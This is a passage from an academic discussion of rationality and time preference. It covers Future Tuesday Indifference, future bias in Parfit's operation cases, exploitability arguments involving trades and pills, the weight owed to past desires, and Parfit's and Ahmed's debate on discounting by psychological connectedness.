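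The philosopher Sharon Street thinks that a person's reasons depend on what that person values. In *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), she defended the Tuesday man as one of what she calls ideally coherent eccentrics, people whose values are bizarre but fit together perfectly. These people are a standard difficulty for views like hers. If the emperor Caligula wanted above all to torture people, and made no mistake of fact or logic, her view seems to imply that he would have reason to do it. The Tuesday man is a less disturbing example because he hurts only himself.

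Chappell's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) sets out Street's defence before arguing against it. Street thinks we can fill in the story in two ways. In one, the man's preferences change at midnight. All through Monday he is content that he has booked an agonising operation for the next day, but when Tuesday comes he is horrified and tries to cancel it. His earlier and later selves are in effect opponents, and the Monday self might well bribe the surgeon to ignore whatever he says on Tuesday morning.

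Chappell adds that it is almost as if a new agent took over the man's body every Tuesday. We may suspect that his selves on the other six days wrong this agent by hurting him against his will. Parfit thought that a young smoker wrongs the old man he will become in much the same way. If this is what troubles us about the Tuesday man, our criticism is moral rather than a charge of irrationality.

In the other way of filling in the story, the man, whom Street calls Indy, has the same preferences all week. On Monday he doesn't care about the pain he will feel on Tuesday, on Tuesday he doesn't care that he is feeling it, and on Wednesday he doesn't care that he felt it. He still has the sensation, but he stays calm, so he may not suffer in the ordinary sense. Chappell compares him to a Buddhist monk who distances himself from the searing pain of hot coals. Perhaps some odd evolutionary history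 gave Indy a mind that goes through this cycle every week.

It makes sense for Indy to have his operation on a Tuesday, because that is when it will trouble him least. He predicts his own reactions correctly and will not try to cancel or look back with regret. He has taken into account everything he values. He is strange, but Street thinks that once we imagine him in detail, it is no longer obvious that he is irrational.

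### Chappell's reply

Chappell objects that Indy no longer illustrates the attitude in question. If the pain hardly bothers him on Tuesdays, then his Tuesday pains may be less bad than his other pains, and he has the ordinary preference for having pain when it will cause him least suffering. Suppose we lock Indy in a dungeon without a calendar. One day he notices that he no longer minds pain and works out that it must be Tuesday. His indifference therefore comes from a weekly change in how he feels, not from the idea of Tuesday.

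Chappell asks us to imagine a man whose psychology is the same every day and whose preferences refer to Tuesdays as such. If he mistook a Tuesday for a Wednesday, pain would be as agonising for him as ever. Chappell then has him choose between two uses of an experience machine, a device that can give a person any experience in full. The machine can make him suffer intensely on Tuesday, after convincing him that it is Wednesday so that he cannot detach himself from the pain, or it can make him suffer moderately on Wednesday.

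By definition, someone who is truly indifferent to future Tuesdays will choose intense suffering on a Tuesday over moderate suffering on a Wednesday. Chappell argues that either choice by Indy is a problem for Street. If Indy chooses the moderate suffering, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays and has been lucky to avoid it until now. If he chooses the intense suffering, he is not the reasonable person he appeared to be.

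This undermines any defence of Indy that depends on his calmness. But Street could say that Indy would choose the intense suffering and that he is still only strange. Chappell answers that such a person seems, intuitively, as irrational as ever. That may be right, but it does not show that he is inconsistent.

The machine is also not strictly necessary. A patient in a dentist's chair can hate the drilling and still not want it to stop, because he would rather have the tooth repaired. A man could likewise hate every minute of his pain on Tuesday and still refuse to exchange it for much milder pain on Wednesday. He would suffer as much as Parfit's original man, but his preference between the two days would never change.

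### Two swaps

The man whose preferences change at midnight can lose by trading in a way that a man with constant preferences cannot. In an invented example, each man expects on Monday to have no pain on Tuesday and 1 unit of pain on Wednesday. A trader offers to swap this for 10 units on Tuesday and none on Wednesday. Early on Tuesday, before any pain has started, the trader offers a second swap to anyone who accepted the first. It would leave him with no pain on Tuesday and 9 units on Wednesday.

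Both men ignore Tuesday's pain on Monday. When Tuesday arrives, the shifting man starts counting that day's pain in full, while the stable man still ignores it. The last three columns show how much pain each arrangement involves, as the men count it.

| Arrangement | Pain on Tuesday | Pain on Wednesday | Both men, on Monday | Shifting man, on Tuesday | Stable man, on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
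| At the start | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After the Monday swap | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| After the Tuesday swap | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The shifting man accepts both offers. On Monday he trades 1 unit of pain on Wednesday for 10 on Tuesday, because he gives no weight to pain on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday comes he does care about that day's pain, so he trades the 10 units for 9 on Wednesday. He ends up with no pain on Tuesday, as in the original arrangement, but 9 units on Wednesday instead of 1. He is exploitable because the trades leave him worse off on Wednesday and better off on no day. On both Monday and Tuesday he would also have preferred the original arrangement to this outcome, since he counts the original as 1 unit of pain and the outcome as 9.

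A sophisticated man would avoid this by realising on Monday that he would accept the second offer and end up with 9 units of pain, so he would refuse the first and keep his 1. But if he could bind himself by bribing the surgeon, as the nobleman did with a legal document, he would accept the first offer and make sure that he could not accept the second. He would then go through 10 units of pain on Tuesday, more than in either of the other arrangements. The trader would gain nothing from the second offer, but the man would be in agony to avoid a mild pain. So even if he never loses by trading, he may still do what Parfit finds irrational.

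The stable man needs no bribe. He accepts the first offer and refuses the second, because he counts the second as taking on 9 units of pain to avoid none. His preference between the two days is the same on Tuesday as it was on Monday. He suffers 10 units on Tuesday, but he is better off on Wednesday than he would have been, so he has not had the kind of loss that makes someone exploitable.

His one weakness is that he gives Tuesdays no weight at all, so he has no objection to an offer that adds 10 units of pain on Tuesday and gives him nothing in return. He has no reason to accept it either, but we might not want his rationality to depend on how he breaks a tie. We can avoid this by supposing that, on every day of the week, he counts Tuesday pain at a thousandth of its size. The 10 units then count as 0.01, so he still prefers them to 1 unit on Wednesday, but he will refuse pain that brings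 him no benefit.

No series of offers can exploit him now. Every swap he accepts must lower his total, and he works out the total with the same weights whatever day it is. If he ended with more pain on some day and less on none, his total would have risen. (A general theorem covers which discount functions make an agent exploitable, but this case needs only the arithmetic.)

The stable man also gives weight to all of his future preferences, since what he wants on Monday for Tuesday is exactly what he will want when Tuesday comes. He gives little or no weight to one part of his welfare, his own pain on Tuesdays. The shifting man's choices conflict because he ignores a preference that he knows he will have. Anyone who thinks that the stable man is irrational too must therefore claim that agony is worth avoiding whatever day it falls on. That claim is about what is worth caring about, so checking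 whether his preferences are consistent cannot establish it.

Counting simplicity as part of coherence might avoid this, since "avoid pain" is a simpler aim than "avoid pain except on Tuesdays", but it is unclear why our aims should be simple unless there is some truth about what we should want. Scientists prefer a simple theory to one with an arbitrary exception at least partly because they think simplicity helps them find the truth. A preference for simplicity would also favor some poor aims, since a person who cares about nothing at all has simpler aims than someone who loves her children.

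### What realists and subjectivists can say

Realists think that some truths about what we have reason to want do not depend on what we do want, so they can simply make the further claim. According to Parfit, the fact that the agony would be much worse is a reason against preferring it, for the stable man as much as for anyone else. The philosopher J. L. Mackie had objected that such values would be too strange to be part of the universe. Parfit replied that ordinary reasons for caring about things don't seem strange. He added that if there could be no such reasons, we should conclude that there are no reasons for believing anything either, and we might as well give up science and philosophy.

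He also borrowed Christine Korsgaard's example of someone so depressed that she doesn't care about anything, but who can still believe that she has a reason to act because she will later regret not acting. The example supports the claim that people can recognise reasons that do not move them. It is less useful against the stable man, who will never regret his choice.

Some philosophers who share Parfit's verdict may still wonder what justifies it. Adams notes that Parfit gives pain a rational importance that he would not give to other sensations, such as the smell of eucalyptus, and offers no argument for the difference. Parfit finds the difference obvious, but Adams points out that this is an appeal to intuition. Parfit had asked defenders of the self-interest theory for an argument when they, too, found something obvious. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, finds a similar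 difficulty with attitudes to time in general: common sense treats some as rational and others as not, but it is surprisingly hard to explain why.

Subjectivists, who think that reasons depend on a person's own attitudes, can say more against the shifting man than Parfit's argument suggests. On Tuesday he will have a reason to stop the pain, because he will want it to stop. If Sobel's transfer principle is correct, he already has a reason on Monday to make stopping it easier. A subjectivist who accepts the principle can therefore criticise him without claiming that anything matters independently of what people want. Those who reject it, such as Shemmer, have to rely on the trading losses or on something else that the man cares about on Monday.

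The principle is harder to apply to the stable man, who even on Tuesday would refuse to exchange his pain for a milder one. A subjectivist might reply that he still hates the sensation while it lasts, and that this dislike gives him a reason to avoid it whatever he thinks about Tuesdays. But then she has to explain why the dislike should outweigh his settled preference, when a dental patient who hates the drill still has good reason to stay in the chair. The obvious difference is that a repaired tooth is worth having and an agonising Tuesday is not, which is the realist's claim.

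Street needs no such explanation, since she accepts that a coherent man may have no reason to avoid agony on Tuesdays. More generally, she thinks no standard independent of people's attitudes could settle such a dispute. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) discusses her example of two communities that use "good" for different properties. Street denies that anything beyond their attitudes makes one community's use of the word better than the other's. The philosopher Timothy Williamson replies that even if the two communities don't disagree, both may be stating truths that do not depend on anyone's mind.

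The same could hold if the stable man used "bad" only for pains on the other six days. When he called his Tuesday agony "not bad" and we called it "bad", we could both be right, because we would mean different things. But he would still have to choose which meaning to go by when he books his operation.

A friend who agrees with Street doesn't have to help the man book the Tuesday operation. She may care about his pain even if he doesn't, and she may try to persuade him to have the operation on Wednesday, or at least refuse to drive him to the hospital on Tuesday. But if he is fully coherent, she will have to admit that he hasn't overlooked any reason to switch days.

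## Past operations and abandoned ambitions

Most people care much less about a pain once it is over, whereas no real person ignores pain on Tuesdays. This common attitude to past pain is a problem for critics who tell the saver to give weight to what she will want at seventy because those wishes will be hers. Her past wishes were hers too, so they seem to have the same claim, as in Shemmer's objection to Sobel. The pains she has already been through seem to have it as well.

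### The patient who hopes the worst is over

A woman wakes up in hospital, unable to remember the day before. The nurse has mixed up the records and can tell her only that she either had a four-hour operation yesterday or will have a one-hour operation tomorrow. *Future-Bias and Practical Reason* (Dougherty, 2015) adapts this case from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. In Parfit's version, the longer operation lasts ten hours. The surgery is completely safe, but surgeons cannot use an anaesthetic because the patient has to cooperate, and a drug afterwards removes the patient's memory of it.

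Most people say they would hope to have had the four-hour operation already. They show future bias, a preference for having one's pains in the past and one's pleasures in the future.

Temporal neutrality implies that she should hope for the opposite, because a life with one hour of agony is better than the same life with four. Yet her hope is hard to explain as a mistake. She knows how long each operation would last, and she will remember neither. She isn't giving in to an impulse, since she has nothing to choose, and the hope does not fade when she thinks it over. People who keep putting off the dentist often suspect they are being foolish, but hardly anyone feels foolish for hoping that an operation is over. Podgorski remarks that it would be bizarre for such a patient to react with relief or a shrug on learning that her operation was still to come. If so, common sense expects people to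 be future-biased and doesn't merely permit it.

Defenders of neutrality have some replies. According to Dougherty, Brink suspects that we favour the earlier operation partly because waiting for pain is itself painful, and his own intuition weakens when he sets the dread aside. He adds that evolution may have given us this bias whether or not it is rational, and that the bias doesn't extend to everything bad, since he might prefer a small disgrace in the future to a larger one in the past. Dread seems too weak to explain the preference, because a day of it would have to be worse than three extra hours of surgery. The point about disgrace is harder to answer, although pain may be different because it matters mainly while someone is feeling it.

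Future bias also has limits. *Memory, Anticipation, and Future Bias* cites two studies in which people gave some weight to past pains and pleasures, contrary to the philosopher Meghan Sullivan's claim that people give them none.

The bias is hard to justify. Someone certain to be tortured this afternoon couldn't change that, but would still much rather it had happened yesterday. This counts against the common justification that there is no point in minding what we can't change. Phillips (2021), in *Why Future-Bias Isn't Rationally Evaluable*, uses this example and mentions an experiment in which people kept the bias even when they supposed they could affect the past.

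Podgorski doubts that the nature of time helps justify caring more about future pain than past pain. If only the present exists, past and future pains are equally unreal. If the past exists and the future does not yet, past pain ought to matter more. Podgorski also imagines a patient who can have one hour of surgery tomorrow or travel back to the Middle Ages and have two hours of surgery there. She would be silly to choose the longer operation just because it is in the past, since she would still have to go through it. So people seem to care about what lies ahead in their own experience, whatever its date. That describes the bias more accurately, but it doesn't explain why anyone should have it.

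### Two pills

Dougherty (2011), in *On Whether to Prefer Pain to Pass*, argues that future bias can leave a risk-averse person worse off, even though nobody can choose between a past pain and a future one. He calls someone risk-averse if she will always give up some average value, however little, to narrow the gap between the better and worse outcomes of an even gamble. She might exchange a lottery ticket that pays either $20 or nothing for one that pays either $10.90 or $8.90, although the second is worth ten cents less on average.

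On Monday his patient learns that she is equally likely to have either of two courses of surgery. The early course is four painful hours on Tuesday and one on Thursday, and the late course is three painful hours on Thursday. She will have amnesia after any operation, but she can check the date on a calendar by her bed. On Monday a doctor offers her a pill that would take 29 minutes off Thursday's pain if she is on the early course and add 31 minutes if she is on the late one. On Wednesday the doctor offers a second pill, which would add 30 minutes on the early course and take off 30 on the late one. The table gives her pain in minutes.

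| Course | Tuesday | Thursday, no pills | Thursday, first pill only | Thursday, both pills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 240 | 60 | 31 | 61 |
| Late | 0 | 180 | 211 | 181 |

On Monday all the pain is in the future, so she faces a total of either 300 minutes on the early course or 180 on the other. The first pill changes these to 271 and 211. It halves the gap but adds one minute to her average pain, and Dougherty supposes she thinks the smaller gap is worth the extra minute. By Wednesday any pain on Tuesday is over. If she disregards it, she now has either 31 minutes left or 211, and the early course is now the one to hope for. The second pill changes these to 61 and 181, narrowing the gap without changing the average. She takes it too, and whichever course she is on, she has one more minute of pain than if she had taken neither pill.

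The man with shifting attitudes to Tuesdays could protect himself by foreseeing the second swap and refusing the first. Dougherty says that his patient would take both pills even if she knew about them from the start, and the arithmetic supports this. Suppose she knows on Monday that she will take the second pill. If she refuses the first, she will have either 330 or 150 minutes of pain, a gap of 180. If she takes it, she will have either 301 or 181, a gap of 120. She will therefore take the first pill, provided she would still accept an extra minute of pain on average to narrow the gap by an hour. To avoid taking both, she needs a way to commit herself on Monday to refusing the second.

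The result counts against combining future bias with risk aversion about pain, and either attitude might be at fault. *Can we turn people into pain pumps?* (2023) accepts that the combination is irrational but argues that we should not infer that one of the attitudes is irrational by itself. Preston Greene and Meghan Sullivan, who also oppose future bias, have argued that risk aversion about pain is the attitude that makes no sense. They reason that twice as much pain is twice as bad, so a person who prefers slightly more than an hour of pain for certain to an even chance of two hours or none must be counting the second hour as worse than the first. Podgorski replies that she may think every hour equally bad and dislike gambling.

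Christian Tarsney found a case that doesn't depend on risk aversion. A demon has given a man named Tim so many identical shocks that he has lost count, and now offers him one more. If Tim takes it, a servant will travel back in time and give him 10,000 shocks over the past few days. If he refuses, the servant will give him 10,005. A man with a strong future bias refuses. Podgorski adds an offer on the first day to make three early shocks painless in exchange for two extra ones after the final choice. Tim accepts, since all five are still in the future. He ends up with 10,002 painful shocks before the final choice and two after it. If he had declined the first offer and taken the last shock, he would have had 10,000 before the choice and one after it. Tarsney himself thinks it reasonable for Tim to refuse the last shock, and readers may not trust their judgement about cases involving time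 travel.

As with the saver's two exchanges, a sure loss may not prove that the patient is irrational. But Podgorski suggests that the two cases differ. Someone whose priorities change with age can think, at each age, that her priorities at the other age are wrong. The patient can't think this on Monday about her attitude on Wednesday, because she has the same attitude on both days, which is to care less about whatever is past. So the patient may be committed to endorsing a pattern of preferences that harms her.

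As Podgorski admits, it is hard to say what this endorsement is, because on Monday she may well wish that she could be neutral on Wednesday. If the idea can be made to work, though, the charge does not apply to the saver, because at thirty she doesn't endorse wanting the flat.

### Dinner on the last possible night

Greene and Sullivan's own argument against future bias, in *Against Time Bias* (2015), is based on regret. Jack wins a meal at a fancy French restaurant and can have it on any night of the coming week. He chooses Monday and enjoys it. On Tuesday he wishes the meal were still to come, so he regrets his choice. He would feel the same after any night but the last. Greene and Sullivan think a well-informed person may rationally choose options he knows he won't regret over ones he knows he will. So if Jack is future-biased, he may rationally put the meal off until the last possible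 night, even if it will be much worse then. They consider this conclusion absurd.

Podgorski answers that if the last meal would be worse, Jack will immediately regret choosing it, while both meals are still ahead of him. If all the meals would be equally good, waiting for the last one is hardly absurd. Podgorski also doubts that avoiding regret should override everything else, and borrows an example about two menus. With the first, you take a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet, and love chocolate ice cream even more, and you get the sorbet. With the second, you take a pill that makes you hate both, the chocolate slightly less, and you get the chocolate. Only the second menu avoids regret, but you would be eating something you hate.

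Dougherty's later paper looks at trade-offs between pleasures or pains and other goods. In his example, Victoria counts past pleasures and pains at a fifth of their size. An orderly lawn is worth 15 to her, an hour of mowing is worth −10, and an hour of sunbathing is worth 10. Beforehand, she prefers sunbathing, at 10, to mowing, at 5 (15 − 10). An hour later, she has learned nothing new about either option, but she wishes she had mowed the lawn. Mowing would now be worth 13 (15 − 2), and sunbathing is worth only 2.

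On another day Victoria decides that her fair share of clearing rubbish from a riverbank would be five unpleasant hours. Once she has finished, those five hours matter no more to her than one future hour, so she wonders whether she has done enough. By this reckoning, she would have to work for twenty-five hours to do her fair share.

Dougherty thinks both changes of mind are irrational, though he knows that some readers disagree. A defender of future bias can say that Victoria's fair share depends on how much she has given up, however little she minds it now. The lawn case is harder for the defender, because the regret follows directly from her preferences. But many people have felt the same regret on a Sunday evening, wishing they had done their chores. Dougherty doesn't expect any one argument to overturn the intuition about the operations, but he hopes that several will gradually weaken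 it.

### Callender and Phillips

Philosophers tend to condemn discounting the future and disagree about discounting the past. Economists often allow future discounting, within limits, and ignore past discounting. In *Is Discounting for Tense Rational?*, Callender (2022) tries to bring the two debates together. He notes that both kinds of discounting usually depend on where the present falls. For example, how much people want a reward in 2027 depends on its being a year away, and seldom on the date itself.

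Someone who halves the weight of a pain for each day of delay is time-consistent. But if we extend her discount function backwards, yesterday's pain counts twice as much as today's and the previous day's four times as much, which is the opposite of what people feel. If the weights instead fall with distance from the present in both directions, the peak moves forward each day, and her trade-offs between fixed dates change. Callender concludes that nobody can discount the past in a time-consistent way, so future bias fails the test economists apply to discounting the future.

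He leaves open whether it is irrational. The time-consistency test gives odd results. A man who discounts at a constant rate passes even if he would accept a hundred hours of agony next week to avoid one hour today, while the patient who is relieved that her operation is over fails. Anyone who finds the patient more reasonable has grounds to doubt that rationality here requires only time consistency.

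Phillips denies that future-biased preferences are either rational or irrational. She argues that we can assess a preference about pleasure or pain only if the person could, in principle, represent both alternatives to herself well enough to compare them. Her representations must include every fact relevant to the preference, and she must be able to imagine the experiences from the inside. Nobody can represent sitting on a round square or standing on a round triangle in this way, so a preference between them would be neither rational nor irrational. The patient seems to have a similar difficulty. She cares that the four-hour operation is over, but when she imagines its pain from the inside, she imagines it going on.

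Many philosophers think that future bias is rational and that caring less about distant pains is not, but they have struggled to explain the difference. An advantage of Phillips's view is that they wouldn't need to, because only the second would be open to assessment. But her condition seems too strict. A patient who prefers complete unconsciousness to agony during surgery can't imagine unconsciousness from the inside, and that preference is surely rational.

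### Blandine's music

The patient gives little weight to her past operation. A separate question is how much weight to give to past desires. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes Blandine, who for years wanted to play in a band and explore the emotional side of life through music. Recently she lost that ambition completely, and she now wants to study particle physics. On the same day, some friends invite her to join their new band and a university offers her a place to study physics, so she has to decide how much weight to give to what she used to want.

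Most people would readily tell Blandine to study physics. The philosopher Richard Brandt said that it would be strange for someone to decide partly on the basis of what he had wanted ten years earlier. One reason is that joining the band would bring Blandine no satisfaction now, and her younger self is not around to enjoy it. People also want many things only on the condition that they still want them later. A boy who wants to drive trains does not usually want to be made to drive them at forty if he has come to hate it. Finally, Blandine's present values may already take account of whatever she learned from her old ones.

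Pettigrew replies that Brandt's view gives past desires no weight in any decision, so a single case in which it is reasonable to give them some would refute it. Parfit and James Griffin suggested the case of a lifelong atheist, here called Bill, who is terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. Many people feel that he shouldn't send for one, apparently because of his earlier values. Pettigrew thinks this doesn't refute Brandt, because Bill still holds those values and fear is tempting him to act against them. He compares Bill with Brenda, an atheist who converts when she sees Michelangelo's *Pietà* on a trip to the Vatican, and who is fatally injured in a car crash on the way home. Her change of heart is genuine, and few people would object if she called a priest.

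Pettigrew relies instead on an example about a family. Roshni's grandmother, who has died, worked long hours to educate Roshni's mother, and later set aside painting and country walks to teach Roshni. Roshni leans slightly against going to university, but she knows her grandmother wanted her to go. If that decides it for her, we wouldn't say she has made a mistake. Blandine's earlier selves also made sacrifices. They practised and studied when they would have liked to be with friends, and she wouldn't have her place at university without that work. Pettigrew concludes that Blandine may give their ambition some weight.

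He then argues that she sometimes must, because a present self who has justly benefited from certain sacrifices by past selves owes their preferences some weight, and more weight the greater the sacrifice. He excludes people who do favours to create a debt, because he thinks they are making investments rather than sacrifices.

Roshni's grandmother kept her wishes until she died, while Blandine gave hers up. Pettigrew responds that we can think of Blandine as a group of selves, each of which kept its values for as long as it existed. The argument is weak if we don't think of her this way. If Blandine is one person who practised in the hope of a career, she made an investment that has benefited her in an unexpected way, and by Pettigrew's own rule an investment creates no debt. She would also seem free to release herself from any debt, as the middle-aged nobleman claims to release his wife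 from her promise.

### A vow made at seventeen

Some people act on values they no longer fully share. One man promised at his Catholic confirmation, at seventeen, to attend Mass every Sunday for the rest of his life. At twenty-seven his relationship with the Church is more complicated, but he still goes at least nineteen weeks out of twenty. He partly enjoys it, for the company, the singing and the time to think about ethics. He also feels that ignoring what he valued at seventeen would erase what is left of that younger self. And he hopes that at thirty-seven he will honour his current commitments, including a pledge to give to charity.

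He made a vow, whereas Blandine only had an ambition, and many people would keep an old promise but ignore an old wish. His hope about being thirty-seven is also a present preference, so even Brandt could accept it as a reason. If he dropped his vow whenever his values changed, he would have little reason to expect his pledge to last. This gives him a reason to keep some old commitments, especially undemanding ones like an hour a week, but it wouldn't give Blandine much reason to spend her life in a band.

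### From past desires to future ones

The saver might argue that if she can ignore what she wanted at ten, she can also ignore what she will want at seventy. Whether this follows depends on why she ignores the earlier wishes. If she ignores them because she doesn't have them now, she can ignore the later ones for the same reason. MacIntosh and Shemmer would accept that. A critic who tells her to count her later wishes because they will be hers needs another reason to leave out the earlier ones, since those were hers too.

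Several of the reasons for ignoring Blandine's former musical ambitions apply only to the past, so they don't justify ignoring the saver's future preferences. Blandine's younger self won't feel disappointed, but the saver will be there at seventy to feel cramped or lonely in the mountains. The saver will also still want the flat when she is living in it, unlike the boy who wanted to drive trains and no longer does. And while Blandine's present values may already reflect what music taught her, the saver has yet to learn whatever old age will teach her. These reasons offer little support for counting a later wish if she would never notice its frustration, or if it came from fatigue or flattery rather than learning.

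Blandine might instead ignore her old ambition because she has come to think it was foolish. The nobleman can say the same about his future greed, so this defence works for both past and future desires. But it depends on what the desire is for, and the saver can't use it because she sees nothing wrong with a flat near her relatives.

Future bias does not help her either. The patient cares less about pain because it is over, which is no reason to neglect pain that is still to come. Future bias also does not settle what to do about past desires, since Blandine's old ambition was for a career she could still have. But if the patient's hope is reasonable, the fact that something belongs to a person's life does not by itself determine how much she should care about it now, and the argument that later preferences count simply because they are one's own needs more support.

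Pettigrew gives an example that would provide a reason to consider the preferences of one's other selves without relying on past sacrifices. A kidnapper holds a group of people and lets only one of them at a time make decisions for everyone. Whoever is deciding seems obliged to consider what the others want, because they have no say. If a person's selves are like that group, Blandine owes something to her younger self, who wanted to play music, and the saver owes something to her future self, who will want the flat.

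## A person who cares less about selves who will resemble her less

The saver may agree that she owes something to herself at seventy but wonder how much. People do more for close friends than for acquaintances, and she may feel much closer to the person she will be next year than to the person she will be in forty years. Parfit thought this could justify caring less about how her life goes in old age. Pettigrew uses the same idea to justify giving less weight to what she will want then.

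### Parfit's argument

In *Personal Identity and Rationality*, Parfit (1982) argues against the claim that a rational person is equally concerned about every part of her future. He grants its defenders, at least for the sake of argument, that a person should care about her future because it is hers, and that she can't rationally care less about a time merely because it is later. But he asks what makes a future hers.

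Most people think of personal identity as all or nothing. Someone about to lose consciousness who asks whether he will ever wake up feels there must be an answer. Parfit thinks identity is more like the survival of a nation, which consists in continuity of population, territory and culture. When these continue only in part, there may be no answer to whether the same nation still exists, and nobody finds this puzzling. He thinks a person's survival likewise consists in psychological continuity and connectedness, which rest on the continuity of the body.

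Some philosophers thought that if this were true, nobody would have reason to care about the future at all. Richard Swinburne wrote that such continuity surely has no value in itself. Parfit replies that the links between our selves look trivial only beside the deeper fact we imagined, and may matter more than anything else once we stop believing in it. He also admits that a change of view about identity doesn't force anyone to care less about the future as a whole. His argument depends on the links coming in degrees:

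1. A person has reason for special concern about her future because it will be hers.
2. Its being hers consists in psychological continuity and connectedness.
3. Connectedness is usually weaker over longer periods.
4. Where a relation that matters is weaker, someone can give it less importance without being irrational.
5. So it is not irrational for her to care less about those parts of her future to which she is less connected.

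The saver can accept that all of her future is equally hers and still base her concern for herself at seventy on how closely her life at thirty is linked to her life then. Parfit compares saying that all of her future is equally hers to saying that all of someone's relatives are equally his relatives. In one sense that is true even of the birds outside his window, since he and they share distant ancestors. But if he leaves most of his money to his children, his cousins can't object that they are relatives too.

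A defender of equal concern might do better to reject the fourth step in this case. Continuity does not come in degrees, and someone could hold that continuity alone justifies full concern. Parfit's argument gives no reason to think such a person is irrational, since its conclusion is only that one may care less.

This discount depends on how much the links weaken, not on how far away the time is, so it is not pure time preference. If the saver expected to be confused by illness all next year and then to recover her memory and character, she could discount next year more than the year after. Parfit also thinks the discount will seldom apply to the near future. A person may be as closely connected to herself in five months, or even five years, as to herself in five minutes, but less closely to herself in fifty years.

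### Delay consistency and stationarity

The philosopher Arif Ahmed objected in 2018 that anyone who discounts in this way is exploitable. His argument, which Pettigrew sets out and answers, relies on two conditions that a discount function may satisfy. Let D(T) be the weight a person gives to her well-being T days from now, with D(0) = 1. The value she puts on a delay from T₁ to T₂ is

V(T₁, T₂) = D(T₂) / D(T₁)

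If V(7, 14) is 0.9, she would exchange one unit of well-being in two weeks for anything more than 0.9 units in one week.

Someone is delay-consistent if, on any given day, V depends only on the length of the delay, so she discounts a week's wait that starts tomorrow exactly as much as one that starts next year. Someone is stationary if she has the same function D every day, with time counted from that day.

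For a stationary person, delay consistency and time consistency are equivalent. On Tuesday she discounts the delay from Wednesday to Thursday by as much as she discounted the delay from Tuesday to Wednesday on Monday. So if she discounted those two delays differently on Monday, by Tuesday she has changed how she weighs Thursday against Wednesday.

In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz showed that a stationary discounter escapes exploitation only if her discounting is exponential, which means that for some fixed number β,

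D(T) = β^T

If she treats all one-day delays alike, each multiplies the weight she gives a future day by the same β, so two days multiply it by β² and three by β³. As each day passes, the weights of all the remaining days rise by the same factor, so she never changes her mind about which of two future schedules is better. Every trade she accepts moves her up the same ranking, so she can't end up with a schedule that is worse than her original one on some day and better on none.

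With any other function, the rate at which she will exchange well-being on one date for well-being on another changes as the dates approach. Pettigrew compares this rate to the exchange rate between two currencies. A trader who knows the rate will change can buy from her at one rate and sell back to her at the other.

### Alice's two trades

Ahmed illustrates this with Alice, whose impatience he exaggerates to keep the numbers simple. She discounts well-being by a factor of 0.8 for a one-day delay that starts in two days, but by a factor of 0.2 for one that starts tomorrow. She is also stationary, so on Monday she values a unit of well-being on Thursday at 0.8 units on Wednesday, but on Tuesday she values it at only 0.2 units on Wednesday.

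She expects 60 units on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. On Monday a trader offers her 30 extra units on Thursday for 20 of her Wednesday units. She counts the 30 as 24 Wednesday units, so she accepts. On Tuesday he offers her 10 extra units on Wednesday for 40 of her Thursday units. She now counts the 40 as 8 Wednesday units, so she accepts again. She ends with 50 units on each day. The last two columns of the table convert everything into Wednesday units, using her weights on Monday and on Tuesday.

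| Trades accepted | Wednesday | Thursday | Value on Monday | Value on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60 | 60 | 108 | 72 |
| Monday's only | 40 | 90 | 112 | 58 |
| Tuesday's only | 70 | 20 | 86 | 74 |
| Both | 50 | 50 | 90 | 60 |

Foresight could save the man whose attitude to Tuesdays shifts, because the trader made the second offer only to people who had accepted the first. Alice's trader will make his Tuesday offer whatever she does on Monday, and she knows she will accept it. If she refuses the Monday trade, she will end up with 70 and 20, which she values on Monday at 86. If she accepts it, she will end up with 50 and 50, which she values at 90, so she accepts. She needs a way to stop herself from trading on Tuesday, which would let her take the Monday trade and keep 40 and 90.

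Her two selves face a prisoner's dilemma. Each prefers to trade whatever the other does, but both would rather keep the original 60 and 60 than have both of them trade. Monday's Alice prefers to trade whether Tuesday's Alice will trade (90 against 86) or not (112 against 108). Tuesday's Alice prefers to trade whether Monday's Alice has traded (60 against 58) or not (74 against 72).

### How the links fade

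To turn this against Parfit, Ahmed has to show that someone whose concern follows her connectedness won't discount exponentially. He asks us to suppose that half of Alice's links to her present self are memories and half are character traits. Half of the remaining memories disappear each day, and so do a fifth of the remaining traits. If her concern matches the proportion of links that survive, her discount function is

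D(T) = ½ · 0.5^T + ½ · 0.8^T

This gives weights of 0.65 for tomorrow, 0.445 for the day after and about 0.319 for the day after that. Delaying a benefit from tomorrow to the day after multiplies its weight by 0.445 / 0.65, or about 0.68. Delaying it by one more day multiplies its weight by 0.319 / 0.445, or about 0.72. This ratio keeps rising towards 0.8, because she soon loses nearly all the memories and only the slowly fading traits remain. Ahmed compares this to a lump of metal made of polonium, which decays fast, and uranium, which decays slowly. The lump loses a large share of its remaining original atoms at first and a smaller share later.

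The same holds for any mixture of links that fade at different steady rates. It also holds if the mixture is in the person deciding rather than in the self she cares about. If Alice's choices averaged the valuations of an impatient and a patient system in her brain, and each system discounted exponentially, her overall discounting would not be exponential.

With these figures, a trader could make only a small profit. On Monday he could offer Alice 28 Thursday units for 20 Wednesday ones, and on Tuesday he could offer her 19.6 Wednesday units for 28.5 Thursday ones. She would accept both trades and go from 60 units on each day to 59.6 on Wednesday and 59.5 on Thursday. Ahmed objects that her attitude allows any such loss at all.

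Nobody loses a fifth of her character in a day, and Parfit said that the discount would seldom apply to the near future, but we can read the figures as losses per decade. The trader would then make his offers when Alice is thirty and forty, about benefits at fifty and sixty. If her concern instead stays level for five years before it starts to fall, her discounting is still not exponential. A trader can then exploit her if she is stationary, by making the offers in the opposite order.

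Adding continuity to Parfit's account does not remove the problem. If half of Alice's concern depends on connectedness and half on continuity, which does not fade while she lives, then continuity works like a link that never breaks, and her concern still has parts that fade at different rates. With the memory and trait figures, the discount factor for a one-day delay rises from 0.88 to 0.91 when the delay starts a day later. Making continuity a condition of caring changes nothing, since she meets that condition for as long as she lives.

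She could instead weight each future day by her confidence that she will still be continuous with the person living then. If the chance of a break in continuity is the same every day, her weights decline exponentially. But this discounts only for uncertainty, which Sidgwick already allowed, so it gives her no reason to care less about a distant day if she is sure the continuity will last until then.

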